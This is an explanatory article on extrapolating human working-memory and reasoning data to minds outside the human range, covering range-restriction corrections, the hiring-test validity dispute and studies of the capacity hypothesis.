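# Extrapolating from human cognitive variation to minds outside the human range

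## The question and the argument behind it

Extrapolating from human cognitive variation means using the differences among people as a guide to minds unlike any person's. People differ in how much they can hold in mind at once, in brain size and in many other measurable ways, and some of these differences correlate with how well they reason. Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn on these patterns, and on similar ones among animals, when asking how capable a machine might become. Memory is the clearest example, since people who can hold more in mind tend to reason better. The question is whether a mind that could hold a thousand times more would reason far better than any human, and whether anyone could say how much better.

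### The parameter and the outcome

A *parameter* is a measurable property of a mind that could take other values, and the *outcome* is what someone hopes to predict from it. Here the parameter is working memory capacity, the amount of information a person can keep available while using it. The outcome is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning.

A common test of working memory capacity measures how many coloured squares a person can remember. In the 2025 experiment *Task-irrelevant abrupt onsets differentially impact value-related orienting and maintenance*, three, six or eight squares appeared on a screen for a quarter of a second. A second after they vanished, one of them came back in its old colour or a new one, and the participant pressed a key for "same" or "different". Suppose a person retains K of the N squares. With probability K/N, the returning square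 is one of those K and the person answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses. A guess of "different" is as likely on trials with a change as on trials without one, so guessing adds equally to the hit rate (the share of changes spotted) and the false-alarm rate (the share of unchanged trials reported as changed). Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate cancels the guesses and leaves K/N, so K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate). Someone who sees six squares, spots 70% of the changes and reports a change on 20% of the unchanged trials has a K of 6 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 3.

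Scores in that experiment, averaged over the three array sizes, ran from 1.78 to 4.89 squares, with a median of 3.16. The best performer held less than three times as much as the worst. The *human range* of a parameter is the span of its values among living people. One laboratory sample covers only part of that range, but this one gives a fair idea of how narrow it is. A capacity a thousand times the median would be 3,160 squares.

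Psychologists still disagree about what such a score measures. *Regulating Memory Use* (August 2026) contrasts the traditional view of capacity, as a structural limit on what a person can maintain, with more recent evidence that ties it to attention control, the ability to keep attention on what matters and drop what no longer does. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, gave 270 people a range of memory tasks and favoured a different explanation, the ability to build, maintain and update arbitrary bindings, such as the link between "red" and "upper left".

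*The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations* names Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices as a hallmark test of fluid intelligence. Each item shows a geometrical pattern with a piece missing, and the test-taker must work out the pattern's rules to choose the piece that fits. For example, every row of a three-by-three grid might contain a circle, a square and a triangle, while the number of dots inside the shapes rises from one in the left column to three in the right. If the bottom row begins with a square holding one dot and a triangle holding two, the missing piece is a circle with three dots. A solver has to keep one rule in mind while looking for the other, so a link with working memory is plausible.

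### Correlation and slope

The *standard deviation* (SD) is the usual measure of how widely people spread around the average. Many test scores roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average and only about one in a billion lies more than six SDs above it.

*Correlation* measures how tightly two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Slope* is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the parameter. The two come apart easily. Take two invented groups of six people, each of whom has done the squares task and a matrix test of 40 items:

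| Squares held | Matrix scores, group A | Matrix scores, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| 3 | 11, 11 | 7, 15 |
| 4 | 12, 12 | 10, 18 |

In group A the correlation is 1, so a person's capacity predicts their matrix score exactly, but an extra square brings only one more correct answer. In group B people with the same capacity differ by eight points and the correlation drops to 0.52, but an extra square brings three more correct answers on average. This gain per square is the slope, which equals correlation × (SD of the outcome ÷ SD of the parameter). For group B, that is 0.52 × (4.69 ÷ 0.82), or about 3.

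To predict how well a larger mind would perform, we need to know the slope, which is how much performance improves with each unit of added capacity. Psychologists mostly report correlations, and a correlation can be high even when extra capacity improves performance very little.

### The inference in writing about AI

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolates from the differences between humans and other apes. He argues that these small differences in brain volume and wiring have had large consequences, so the much greater changes possible in machines will probably have greater ones. He also puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information and writes that digital minds could have larger working memories, which might let them intuitively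 grasp complex relationships that people can handle only by laborious calculation.

Sotala (2012) similarly argues in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that more parallel computing power might give a mind "something like a greater working memory equivalent", letting it run more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. His evidence is that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list working memory among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power, and judge that it could be "dramatically larger than humans'".

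All of these writers hedge, and none of them extrapolates the human trend to a specific number. The argument that would justify doing so is still worth spelling out, because even their hedged claims rely on parts of it.

### Five premises

1. Among humans, the parameter and the outcome go together.
2. The parameter produces the difference in outcome.
3. The relation keeps its form outside the human range.
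4. The other mind has more of the same parameter.
5. The units keep their meaning there.

Therefore, one can read the other mind's outcome off the human trend.

For group B, the trend is the line score = 2 + 3 × squares held, so a mind that held 3,000 squares should score 9,002. That score is absurd for a 40-item test, which is a first sign that the argument has a problem, though more than one premise could be at fault.

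Frischkorn and Oberauer's *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands* supports the claim that working memory capacity and fluid intelligence go together in people, describing the correlation as strong. If a parameter showed no correlation with the outcome, there would be no trend to extend, but the parameter could still matter. For example, Bostrom gives 120 metres a second as the top speed at which human nerve fibres carry signals, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light. Since no one has a brain with optical links, comparing people cannot show what a mind would gain from them.

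A more serious worry is that the correlation between memory and reasoning may not be causal. Taller schoolchildren tend to know more words because they are older, but making a child taller would not teach them any. Similarly, if attention control raised both memory scores and matrix scores, enlarging memory alone might not improve reasoning. The correlation would still predict people's scores, since a new person with a high memory score would probably have good attention control too. But an engineer can enlarge a machine's memory without improving its attention control, so the correlation could be useless for predicting the effect of that change.

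Even if capacity causes the differences in score, the shape of the relation is still open. A straight line fits Group B's scores, but a curve that rises with the natural logarithm of capacity, score = 11 + 9 × ln(squares held ÷ 3), fits them almost as well. At two, three and four squares the line gives 8, 11 and 14, and the curve gives 7.4, 11 and 13.6. Individual scores scatter four points either side, so nobody could choose between the two from the data. At 3,000 squares, however, the line gives 9,002 and the curve gives 73. If the premise about the shape of the relation is false, the predicted size can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, even though every human measurement was right.

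This sort of levelling off is common in computer engineering. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala himself cites, n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of its work that can run in parallel. If nine tenths of the work can run in parallel, two processors make the program 1.8 times as fast, but a thousand make it only 9.9 times as fast, because the remaining tenth has to run step by step. Sotala also notes, following the computer scientist John Gustafson, that extra processors can let a program handle a bigger problem in finer detail even when they save no time. A limit on speed therefore need not limit other kinds of improvement, but the example shows that a thousandfold increase in a parameter guarantees little.

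The fourth premise is that the quantity the other mind has more of is the same quantity that the human trend describes. Bostrom warns that it would be misleading to compare human working memory directly with the amount of RAM, the fast temporary storage, in a digital computer. Genewein and colleagues list working memory in the same entry as the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet, which looks more like human long-term memory. It is also unclear whether a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, corresponds to human working memory. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) classes it as external working space, like the paper on which people do sums. On that view, a model with a long context window resembles a person with many notebooks. If the quantities differ, the human trend may be correct and still not apply to the machine, because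 nobody knows the machine's value for the quantity that the trend describes.

Units are a problem for both capacity and reasoning ability. In the coloured-squares experiment the arrays held three, six or eight squares, so the highest possible average score was (3 + 6 + 8) ÷ 3, or 5.67, and even a mind that could hold 3,000 squares would score only 5.67. Larger arrays would fix this, because the number of squares held is a meaningful measure at any size. Reasoning ability has no such natural count. The test has 40 items, so a score of 9,002 would not describe any ability. Standard deviations may not help either. If the standard deviation of capacity were three quarters of a square and the average were three squares, a mind that held 3,000 would be about 4,000 standard deviations above average, while only about one person in a billion is more than six above.

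*Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, illustrates the difficulty with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel would do only a bit better than one. But it is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the *quality* of someone's intelligence by ten, or how search speed would change with IQ. Until there is a scale that stays meaningful far above human performance, a numerical forecast of this kind cannot be checked and is probably too vague to be wrong.

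### Two weaker conclusions

Even if the strong conclusion fails because the curve bends or the scale runs out, it may still be true that more of the parameter always makes for better reasoning. This conclusion about *direction* still needs the causal premise and the sameness of the parameter. But the relation doesn't have to be a straight line, as long as it never turns downward, and the units need only put minds in the right order. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) draws a conclusion of roughly this kind. Human brains work under tight constraints on cell count, energy, memory capacity and much else, and some possible minds would escape some or all of these constraints. Carlsmith takes the variation in ability among humans and across species as one sign that such minds could reason much better than people do. "Much better" is a slightly stronger claim than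 one about direction alone, but it doesn't commit him to a figure.

Extrapolating from human variation can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Genewein and colleagues report N. Lawrence's argument about a related parameter, the rate at which a mind exchanges information with the world. Humans communicate through a narrow channel, and Lawrence thinks this forces them to build deep models of the world and a hierarchy of abstractions. A machine with a wide channel may not need such abstractions and so may never form them. If something similar held for memory, a mind that could remember every detail might have less reason to find the rule that makes the details unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data seems to produce systems that reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

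Knowing the direction of an effect but not its size is also not enough for some uses of the inference. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which is a claim about size and speed. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders, including Bostrom, have not adequately supported. His argument is compatible with the view that more capacity always helps.

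The other conclusion that still holds is about *size a short way past the range*. At five squares, just above the highest score in the coloured-squares experiment, group B's line gives 17 and the logarithmic curve gives 15.6. At six they give 20 and 17.2. The two shapes differ more than a hundredfold at 3,000 squares, but here they are close enough for a rough forecast, and the matrix test still has items left to measure performance in this range. The forecast assumes that the mind otherwise works like a human one and that the mechanism doesn't change just beyond the last observed person. Human data alone cannot rule out such a change, but experiments might. Bostrom points out that with a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, researchers could easily try adding neurons to a particular area of the cortex. They could then test the result before adding more, so that each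 forecast reached only a little way past the last measurement.

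## Range restriction

The evidence for the first premise, that the parameter and the outcome vary together among people, is usually a correlation, and the size of a correlation depends on who is in the sample. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* illustrates this with 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. In the whole group, the scores correlate at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, as an elite college might require, the correlation is only 0.43. The high scorers' SAT scores vary only about half as much as the whole group's, so SAT differences explain less of the spread in their ACT scores.

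*Range restriction* is the change in a correlation when a sample covers only part of the range found in the population of interest. Living people might be such a sample of minds in general. If minds could hold anywhere from zero to thousands of squares in memory, every study of human memory has covered only a small part of the range, and the correlations found may understate how much memory matters. Statisticians have a formula for estimating the correlation in a wide group from the correlation in a narrow one, and one might try to apply it to minds.

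### Direct and indirect restriction

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, use the GRE, a graduate admissions test, to explain the two forms of range restriction. A university wants to know how well the test predicts performance among its applicants, but it has graduate grades only for the students it admitted. If it admitted applicants from the highest GRE score down, the restriction is *direct*, because it selected on the same score it is evaluating. If it selected on something that correlates with GRE scores, such as undergraduate grades and letters of recommendation, the restriction is *indirect*.

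The difference matters because direct restriction leaves the slope unchanged and indirect restriction generally doesn't. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulated 5,000 people whose test scores correlated at 0.60 with their performance. Keeping only the upper half by test score lowered the correlation to 0.398. The slope didn't change, since dropping the low scorers doesn't affect the performance of anyone who remains. They then kept the upper half on a third variable, which correlated at 0.90 with the test. The correlation fell to 0.414, and the slope fell too. Low scorers on the test stayed in the sample only if they did unusually well on the third variable, which was also associated with better performance. They therefore performed better than low scorers in general, which flattened the line.

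### The correction formula

Karl Pearson published a correction for direct restriction in 1903, and psychologists now know it as Thorndike's Case 2. Call the correlation and the parameter's SD in the restricted sample r and s, and the same quantities in the full population R and S. Then

R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²)

Group B from the previous section shows where this comes from. Its scores rose by three answers per square, and the SD of capacity was 0.82, so differences in capacity alone gave the scores an SD of 3 × 0.82, or about 2.45 points. The scatter around the trend had an SD of 4 points. Independent sources of spread combine as squares, so the total SD was √(2.45² + 4²) = 4.69. The correlation was the SD due to capacity divided by the total SD, or 2.45 ÷ 4.69 = 0.52.

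Now imagine a population whose capacities are ten times as spread out. If an extra square is still worth three answers and the scatter is still four points, the trend spreads the scores by 24.5 points, the total SD is √(24.5² + 4²) = 24.8, and the correlation is 0.99. Pearson's formula is this calculation in general form. Measured in SDs of the outcome in the restricted sample, the trend contributes r and the scatter contributes √(1 − r²). Widening the population multiplies the trend's contribution by S/s and leaves the scatter as it was. For a correlation of 0.30 in the restricted sample, the results are:

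| SD ratio (S/s) | Spread due to the trend | Scatter | Corrected correlation R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 30.00 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |

The correlation r rises towards 1 as the range widens because the trend covers more ground while the scatter around it stays the same. This assumes that the slope and the amount of scatter are constant across the whole population. Where that roughly holds, the correction formula works well. For the college applicants above 1200, r was 0.43, and the whole group's SD was about 1.95 times theirs. The formula corrects 0.43 to 0.68, close to the whole group's 0.66.

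A weak correlation among people is poor evidence that a parameter is unimportant. If the assumptions held, a parameter that correlated at only 0.1 with reasoning among humans would correlate at 0.71 in a population ten times as varied. Range restriction can also reverse the ranking of parameters. Dunbar and Linn describe two predictors that correlate with performance at 0.50 and 0.45 in the full population, but at 0.29 and 0.33 among the top 30% on the first predictor. A property of the brain could likewise seem to matter less than others only because people happen to be unusually alike in it.

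But the formula cannot show that a strong relation exists outside the sample, because it assumes that the straight line continues there. Suppose matrix scores rise by three points per square up to five squares and then stay at 17. Group B's data would be unchanged, because nobody in it held more than four squares. In a population of minds spread evenly between 2 and 100 squares, with the same four-point scatter, the SD of capacity is about 35 times that of group B. The formula gives an R above 0.99 for this population, but the actual correlation is 0.06.

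### What happens when the assumptions fail

Psychologists have long known about this weakness. In *Correction for Range Restriction*, a technical report for the US Air Force, Carretta and Ree (2021) list six correction procedures and describe all six as inappropriate when the relation is non-linear. They still recommend correcting in most cases, and report a study of aptitude scores in which the corrected figure was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one at every degree of selection, down to the top tenth. They also mention authors who disagree with using corrections, including one who concluded in 1976 that "the safest recourse is to not use them".

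The corrected figure can be too high or too low, depending on how the regression line curves. In the studies that Dunbar and Linn review, it was too low when the slope was shallower at the extremes of the predictor than in the middle, and too high when the slope was steeper there. It also tended to be too high when there was less scatter at the extremes. They think shallower slopes at the extremes are probably more common in practice, which would make the correction conservative overall.

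That reassurance doesn't apply to minds with far larger capacities. A hiring study samples the upper part of the range, so if the curve flattens towards the top, the slope is shallower in the sample than in the population, and the corrected figure is too low. In the forecast about minds, people are the lower part of the range. If the curve flattens above them, as in the example with the ceiling at 17, the human slope is steeper than the slope beyond, and the corrected figure is too high.

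Most of the early tests violated one assumption at a time, but in 1983 Gross and Fleischman tested violations of two together in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. They built six data sets from the test scores and school records of 913 children, each with an outcome, a predictor and a second predictor that correlated at about 0.60 with the first. In every set, the relation was curved, or the scatter was uneven, or both. They then selected between 20% and 90% of the children by five rules, which ranged from using only the first predictor to using only the second. Since they had everyone's scores, they could compare each corrected correlation with the true one.

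Whenever the second predictor affected selection, the correction was accurate only if selection was mild. It was off by at most 14% with 90% of the children kept, but by up to 21% with 80% kept and up to 37% with 70% kept. In five of the six data sets, the corrected correlation was still better than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, the curve grew steeper towards the top while the scatter shrank. There the corrected correlation was much too high, and the uncorrected one was closer to the truth in nearly every case. Gross and Fleischman conclude that whether to correct depends on what one already knows about the shape of the relation. For minds outside the human range, that shape is in doubt, and nearly all of the population is missing from the sample.

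Not knowing how selection worked can cause even larger errors. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two abilities that correlated at 0.50 and kept only the people whose summed scores were in the upper half. The correlation dropped to 0.05. Someone weak in one ability could be selected only by being very strong in the other, and these uneven profiles cancelled out most of the positive relation. When the two abilities were initially unrelated, the same cut produced a correlation of −0.47. Applying the formula for direct restriction to the 0.05 raised it only to 0.07, but a formula that modelled the selection correctly recovered the full 0.50.

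The same pattern appeared in real data from 1,787 students who had passed the Belgian entrance examination for medicine and dentistry. Among these students, science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13. The formula for direct range restriction raised the estimate to 0.16, while the correct formula, which used the students' total examination scores, raised it to 0.46.

If people are a restricted sample of minds at all, evolution restricted them. It acted on many properties at once rather than setting a cut-off on one, such as working memory, and it may well have let strength in one property make up for weakness in another. A correct formula would need the equivalent of the Belgian total scores, and no such record exists.

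Sampling error is a further problem. For a sample of 100 people and a corrected correlation of 0.5, Dunbar and Linn put the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, at 0.198 when the SD ratio is 3, so the range within two standard errors of 0.5 is 0.10 to 0.90. When the ratio is 1,000, the formula turns a human correlation of 0.05 into an R above 0.99, and one of −0.05 into an R below −0.99. A sample of 100 people is too small to distinguish 0.05 from −0.05, so chance could determine whether the formula makes the parameter look almost perfectly helpful or almost perfectly harmful.

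### The dispute over hiring tests

Even with a real population and an SD ratio below 2, specialists can disagree widely about the corrected figure. Employers want to know how well a test of cognitive ability would predict job performance among everyone who applies, but they can observe the performance only of the people they hired. An influential summary from 1998 puts the correlation at 0.51, a figure from John Hunter's analysis of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test used by the US Employment Service. The raw average was 0.28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Hunter did not have the SD of applicants' test scores, which the last correction requires, so he used the SD of the pooled scores of workers in many different jobs. This gave a ratio of 1.5.

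Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that a ratio of 1.5 was not credible. Most of the people in these studies already had their jobs when they took the test, and none of the employers had used it to choose them, so any restriction was indirect. Indirect restriction narrows the spread of scores only slightly unless the test correlates strongly with whatever the employer did use. Suppose an employer hires by interview, and interview ratings correlate at 0.50 with the test, about the highest correlation between different hiring methods that they found. If the employer hires more than a tenth of applicants, the SD among those hired will be at least 90% of the SD among applicants, and the correction will usually add less than 10%. A later set of 264 studies of the same test battery had a ratio of 1.06.

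Their own estimate for cognitive tests is 0.31, with no correction for range. Leaving the range correction out of Hunter's calculation would give 0.36, so the correction accounts for only part of the drop from 0.51. The rest comes from averaging in other studies. But the SD ratio alone makes a large difference. Starting from 0.36, the Case 2 formula gives 0.50 with a ratio of 1.5 and 0.38 with a ratio of 1.06.

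Sackett and colleagues find the same fault in a 2003 meta-analysis of European studies, which took a ratio of 1.61 from 20 of its 120 studies, applied it to all of them and arrived at an estimate of 0.62. Most of the 120 had tested current employees, for whom a ratio that large is unlikely. Without the range correction, the estimate is 0.40.

Other specialists have argued that the error is in the opposite direction. Hunter and colleagues estimated in 2006 that earlier work had underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%, because it applied the formula for direct range restriction to indirect restriction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected to the advice against correcting studies of current employees, pointing to hiring practices that would restrict the range substantially.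 Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that such practices are uncommon. They endorse correction when researchers have the necessary information about applicants. Without that information, they think, leaving the results uncorrected usually leads to only a modest underestimate.

The two sides agree about the formula and the population it should describe. They disagree only about the spread of test scores among applicants. Employers could have settled this by testing the applicants and keeping the results.

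### No reference population for minds

A corrected correlation describes a particular population, and its value depends on which population is chosen. Dunbar and Linn report a correlation of 0.19 between test scores and course grades among 332 Marine Corps trainees on a communications course. The correlation was 0.56 when corrected to the whole American youth population of 1980, and 0.47 when corrected to the upper 80% of that population, a rough stand-in for those eligible to serve. Both corrected figures are legitimate because they describe different groups, so the researcher has to say which group is meant.

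For most questions about people, there is an obvious reference population, and someone has already measured its SD. *Direct Selection* uses the example of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The SD of IQ in the American population is 15, according to the test's published norms. If the SD among members were 5, the ratio of the population's SD to the members' SD would be 3.

There are no norms for "all possible minds", and measurement alone couldn't supply them, because a list of the minds that could exist doesn't specify how many there are of each kind, and the SD depends on those proportions. Suppose humans hold three squares on average, with an SD of 0.75, and machines hold 3,000. Suppose also that capacity and reasoning correlate at 0.30 among the humans. If one mind in a billion is a machine, the SD of the mixed population is barely larger than the human SD, and the formula gives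 an R of 0.30. If one in a million is a machine, R is 0.79, and if one in a thousand is, R is over 0.99. These cases differ only in the proportion of machines, since the machines' capacity and the slope and scatter assumed by the formula stay the same. If capacity has no upper limit, one can choose a population that brings R as close to 1 as one likes, and this works for any parameter with a positive correlation among humans, however small.

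The correction would serve no purpose for a narrower, well-defined population, such as all the AI systems in use in a given year. Employers need it because rejected applicants never do the job, so their performance stays unknown. A researcher who found a way to measure the parameter in each existing system could calculate the SD, but could also give the systems a reasoning test and observe the relation directly. For machines that do not exist yet, neither the spread of the parameter nor the outcome is available, and a forecast about any one of them would need the slope beyond the human range, which the formula takes as given.

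## Whether working memory capacity causes reasoning ability

The rate at which people's reasoning scores rise with working memory capacity is a guide to minds with more capacity only if the extra capacity causes the higher scores. Psychologists disagree about whether it does, and even about how strongly capacity and reasoning ability are correlated.

### How strong the correlation is

Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, pooled 86 samples and concluded that working memory and general intelligence are distinct, although several psychologists had claimed in the preceding years that they are identical or nearly so. The correlations between working memory and Raven's matrices in their analysis ranged from about 0.31 to 0.64, according to Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014), in *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*. A reply in the same journal that year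 agreed that the two are distinct but argued that they are more strongly linked than Ackerman and colleagues had suggested. It reanalysed 14 data sets from more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72.

The disagreement is partly about the outcome, since Ackerman and colleagues asked about general intelligence and the reply was about reasoning. The rest is largely about measurement. The reply relied on latent-variable studies, in which each person takes several memory tests and several reasoning tests, and researchers estimate what the tests of each kind have in common. Scores on any single test also depend on abilities the test isn't meant to measure. In operation span, for example, people check sums while trying to remember a letter after each one, so a good score depends partly on arithmetic.

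These impurities weaken the correlation between individual tests. Suppose memory and reasoning ability correlate at 0.72, and one test of each correlates at 0.7 with the ability it measures. The two tests would correlate at only 0.72 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.35. Little and colleagues found a similar gap among 126 people in Australia. Operation span alone correlated at 0.36 with Raven's matrices, but the average of four memory tasks correlated at 0.56.

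A correlation of 0.72 means that the two abilities share about half their variance (0.72² = 0.52), and that people one SD above average in capacity will be, on average, 0.72 SDs above average in reasoning. The slope looks less impressive in raw scores. In a 2019 study of 256 undergraduates, the SD was 0.75 for the number of coloured squares held and 3.28 for correct answers on 18 matrix problems. Memory and reasoning tests in that study correlated at 0.24 on average. If squares and matrices also correlated at 0.24, each extra square went with about one more correct answer (0.24 × 3.28 ÷ 0.75 = 1.05). None of these figures shows that increasing a person's capacity would improve their reasoning.

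### The capacity hypothesis

The *capacity hypothesis* is the claim that people reason better because they can hold more items in mind at once. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, proposed a mechanism for this in Raven's matrices. They broke each problem into rules and counted how many a solver needs. The matrix of shapes and dots described earlier needs two. Someone who finds only some of a problem's rules can still choose a wrong answer, because some of the wrong options fit those rules.

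Carpenter and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud as they worked through 34 problems. The students compared neighbouring figures two at a time and described the rules one by one, typically with several seconds in between, so they had to hold on to the rules already found. The students made more errors on problems with more rules, and the number of rules accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates between problems. (This count leaves out rules under which a feature simply stays the same along a row.)

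They then wrote two computer programs that solved the problems in the same step-by-step way. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student, and BETTERAVEN performed like one of the best. BETTERAVEN could keep track of more goals at once, as the capacity hypothesis requires, but it could also discover more abstract rules. Together, these two improvements were enough to reproduce the best students' performance, but the comparison doesn't show how much memory contributes by itself.

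A second experiment came closer to separating the two. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a pyramid of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the smaller pyramid on top of it, which requires first clearing that pyramid's largest disk, and so on. Carpenter and colleagues first taught 45 students this strategy, so they didn't have to discover a rule and only had to keep track of unfinished goals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's matrices. Among the 34 highest scorers on the matrices, the correlation was 0.57, a drop to be expected from range restriction.

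The puzzle removes the need to find rules, but it doesn't isolate memory storage. The correlation would be high whether players forget which disk to move next because they run out of room in memory or because their attention wanders from a goal they had room to hold.

### Testing the hypothesis item by item

Researchers can test the capacity hypothesis by comparing problems with different numbers of rules. Almost everyone can hold one rule in mind, so a larger working memory should make little difference on a one-rule problem, but on a four-rule problem, people with small working memories should lose track while people with large ones succeed. If capacity is the cause, its correlation with success should rise with the number of rules. For each problem, researchers score the answers as 0 or 1 and correlate those scores with working memory capacity.

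A 2005 study divided Raven's matrices into quarters by difficulty, correlated each quarter with operation span, and found that the correlation did not rise with difficulty. *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations* reports that the correlations were much the same for the first three quarters. The 2005 researchers concluded that differences in how many things people can hold in mind do not explain the link between working memory and intelligence.

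In 2011, Wiley and colleagues also found no rise, but the correlations were highest on problems that called for a new combination of rules. They suggested that rules from earlier problems get in the way, and that people with high memory scores are better at setting them aside. Little and colleagues looked for the same effect in their own data and didn't find it.

The 2019 study used a purer measure of storage, the coloured-squares task, alongside two span tasks that combine remembering with other work. The students held 3.28 squares on average. They attempted 18 matrix problems in ten minutes, 17 of which the researchers could classify by number of rules. Problems with more rules were harder, so the count did reflect difficulty. But scores varied less on those problems, which could have hidden a rise, so the researchers corrected for range restriction. The table gives their corrected correlations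 beside the uncorrected ones from 2011:

| Memory measure | 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 4 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation span (2011) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Coloured squares (2019) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Two span tasks (2019) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

None of the differences within the 2019 rows is statistically significant. With 256 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the study could have missed a modest rise but probably not a steep one. The researchers concluded that working memory capacity, however one measures it, is not a causal factor in differences in fluid intelligence.

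### The study that found a rise

Little and colleagues found that working memory correlated more strongly with success on harder matrix problems. They suspected that earlier studies had missed this because a single memory task is a noisy measure. They first simulated 255 people, giving each a memory score and a total matrix score, and then distributed right and wrong answers so that most people solved the early problems and few solved the last ones. When the two scores correlated at 0.3, close to the 0.33 of the 2011 study, the correlation between memory score and success on individual problems was nearly the same at every difficulty, but it rose with difficulty when the two scores correlated more strongly.

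The real data followed the same pattern. When memory was measured by the average of four tasks, the correlation rose from about 0.13 on the earliest problems to about 0.3 on the last. With operation span alone, the rise was too small to be statistically significant. Little and colleagues found the same result with an easier version of the test. They also found that a larger memory helped more on problems with more rules, as the capacity hypothesis predicts.

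One earlier result doesn't fit their explanation neatly. In 1993 Salthouse reported an overall correlation of 0.59 and still found no rise. Little and colleagues point out that his participants ranged from students to people in their seventies, and that memory and matrix scores both decline with age. Pooling the age groups would have inflated the correlation, and they think it was much lower among people of the same age.

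Their simulation also weakens the case for storage. The simulated people held no rules in mind, and their memory scores were linked to the matrices only through the total score. The correlations still rose, because nearly everyone solves the early problems and only people with high totals solve the late ones. The simulation would give the same result if attention control were responsible for the whole link between memory and reasoning. Any strong correlation should therefore rise over a test that starts out easy, whatever its cause.

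### Why a flat correlation proves little

The absence of a rise is just as hard to interpret. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test*, the causal role of memory, simulated people for whom the capacity hypothesis was true by construction. In the simplest of their three models, the probability of solving a problem is

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

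Here b is the number of rules in the problem, and θ is the person's ability, which is their capacity plus the effect of everything else that helps, such as motivation. The constant a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and b, and g is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/8 because each problem has eight options. With a = 2 and nothing but capacity affecting ability, the formula gives these probabilities for two people who can hold three and four rules:

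| Rules in the problem | Holds three | Holds four | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | over 99% | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 9 |
| 3 | 56% | 90% | 33 |
| 4 | 23% | 56% | 33 |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 9 |
| 6 | 13% | 14% | 1 |

Capacity is the only cause of success here apart from guessing, but an extra unit of it makes a large difference only when the problem is about as demanding as the person can manage. With or without that unit, the person succeeds on easier problems and mostly guesses on harder ones. In the simulations, the correlation was likewise highest where the group's average capacity matched the number of rules. It rose with the number of rules in groups with high average capacity and fell in groups with low average capacity.

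In another of their models, memory is a limited resource that people divide equally among the rules. Someone with three units can give all three to a single rule, but only three quarters of a unit to each of four rules. In this model, the correlations mostly fell as the number of rules increased, even though capacity was still a cause.

The students in the 2019 study held 3.28 squares on average. If a rule takes up as much room in memory as a coloured square, the table implies that their correlations should have risen between one rule and three. But nobody has shown that rules and squares take up equal room. If a rule takes up twice as much, the average student could hold only 1.64 rules, and the correlations should have peaked at one or two. The flat result is evidence against a version of the hypothesis in which a rule takes up as much memory as a square and all problems depend equally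 sharply on capacity, but it is little evidence for or against other versions.

People may also change their approach on hard problems. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* describes a strategy of constructing the answer mentally before choosing among the options. Early findings suggested that people use this strategy less as problems get harder, supposedly because it demands too much memory. If so, hard problems might not depend on memory more than easy ones do, even if a large memory helps whenever people construct the answer. The evidence is mixed on whether strategy accounts for the link between memory and reasoning.

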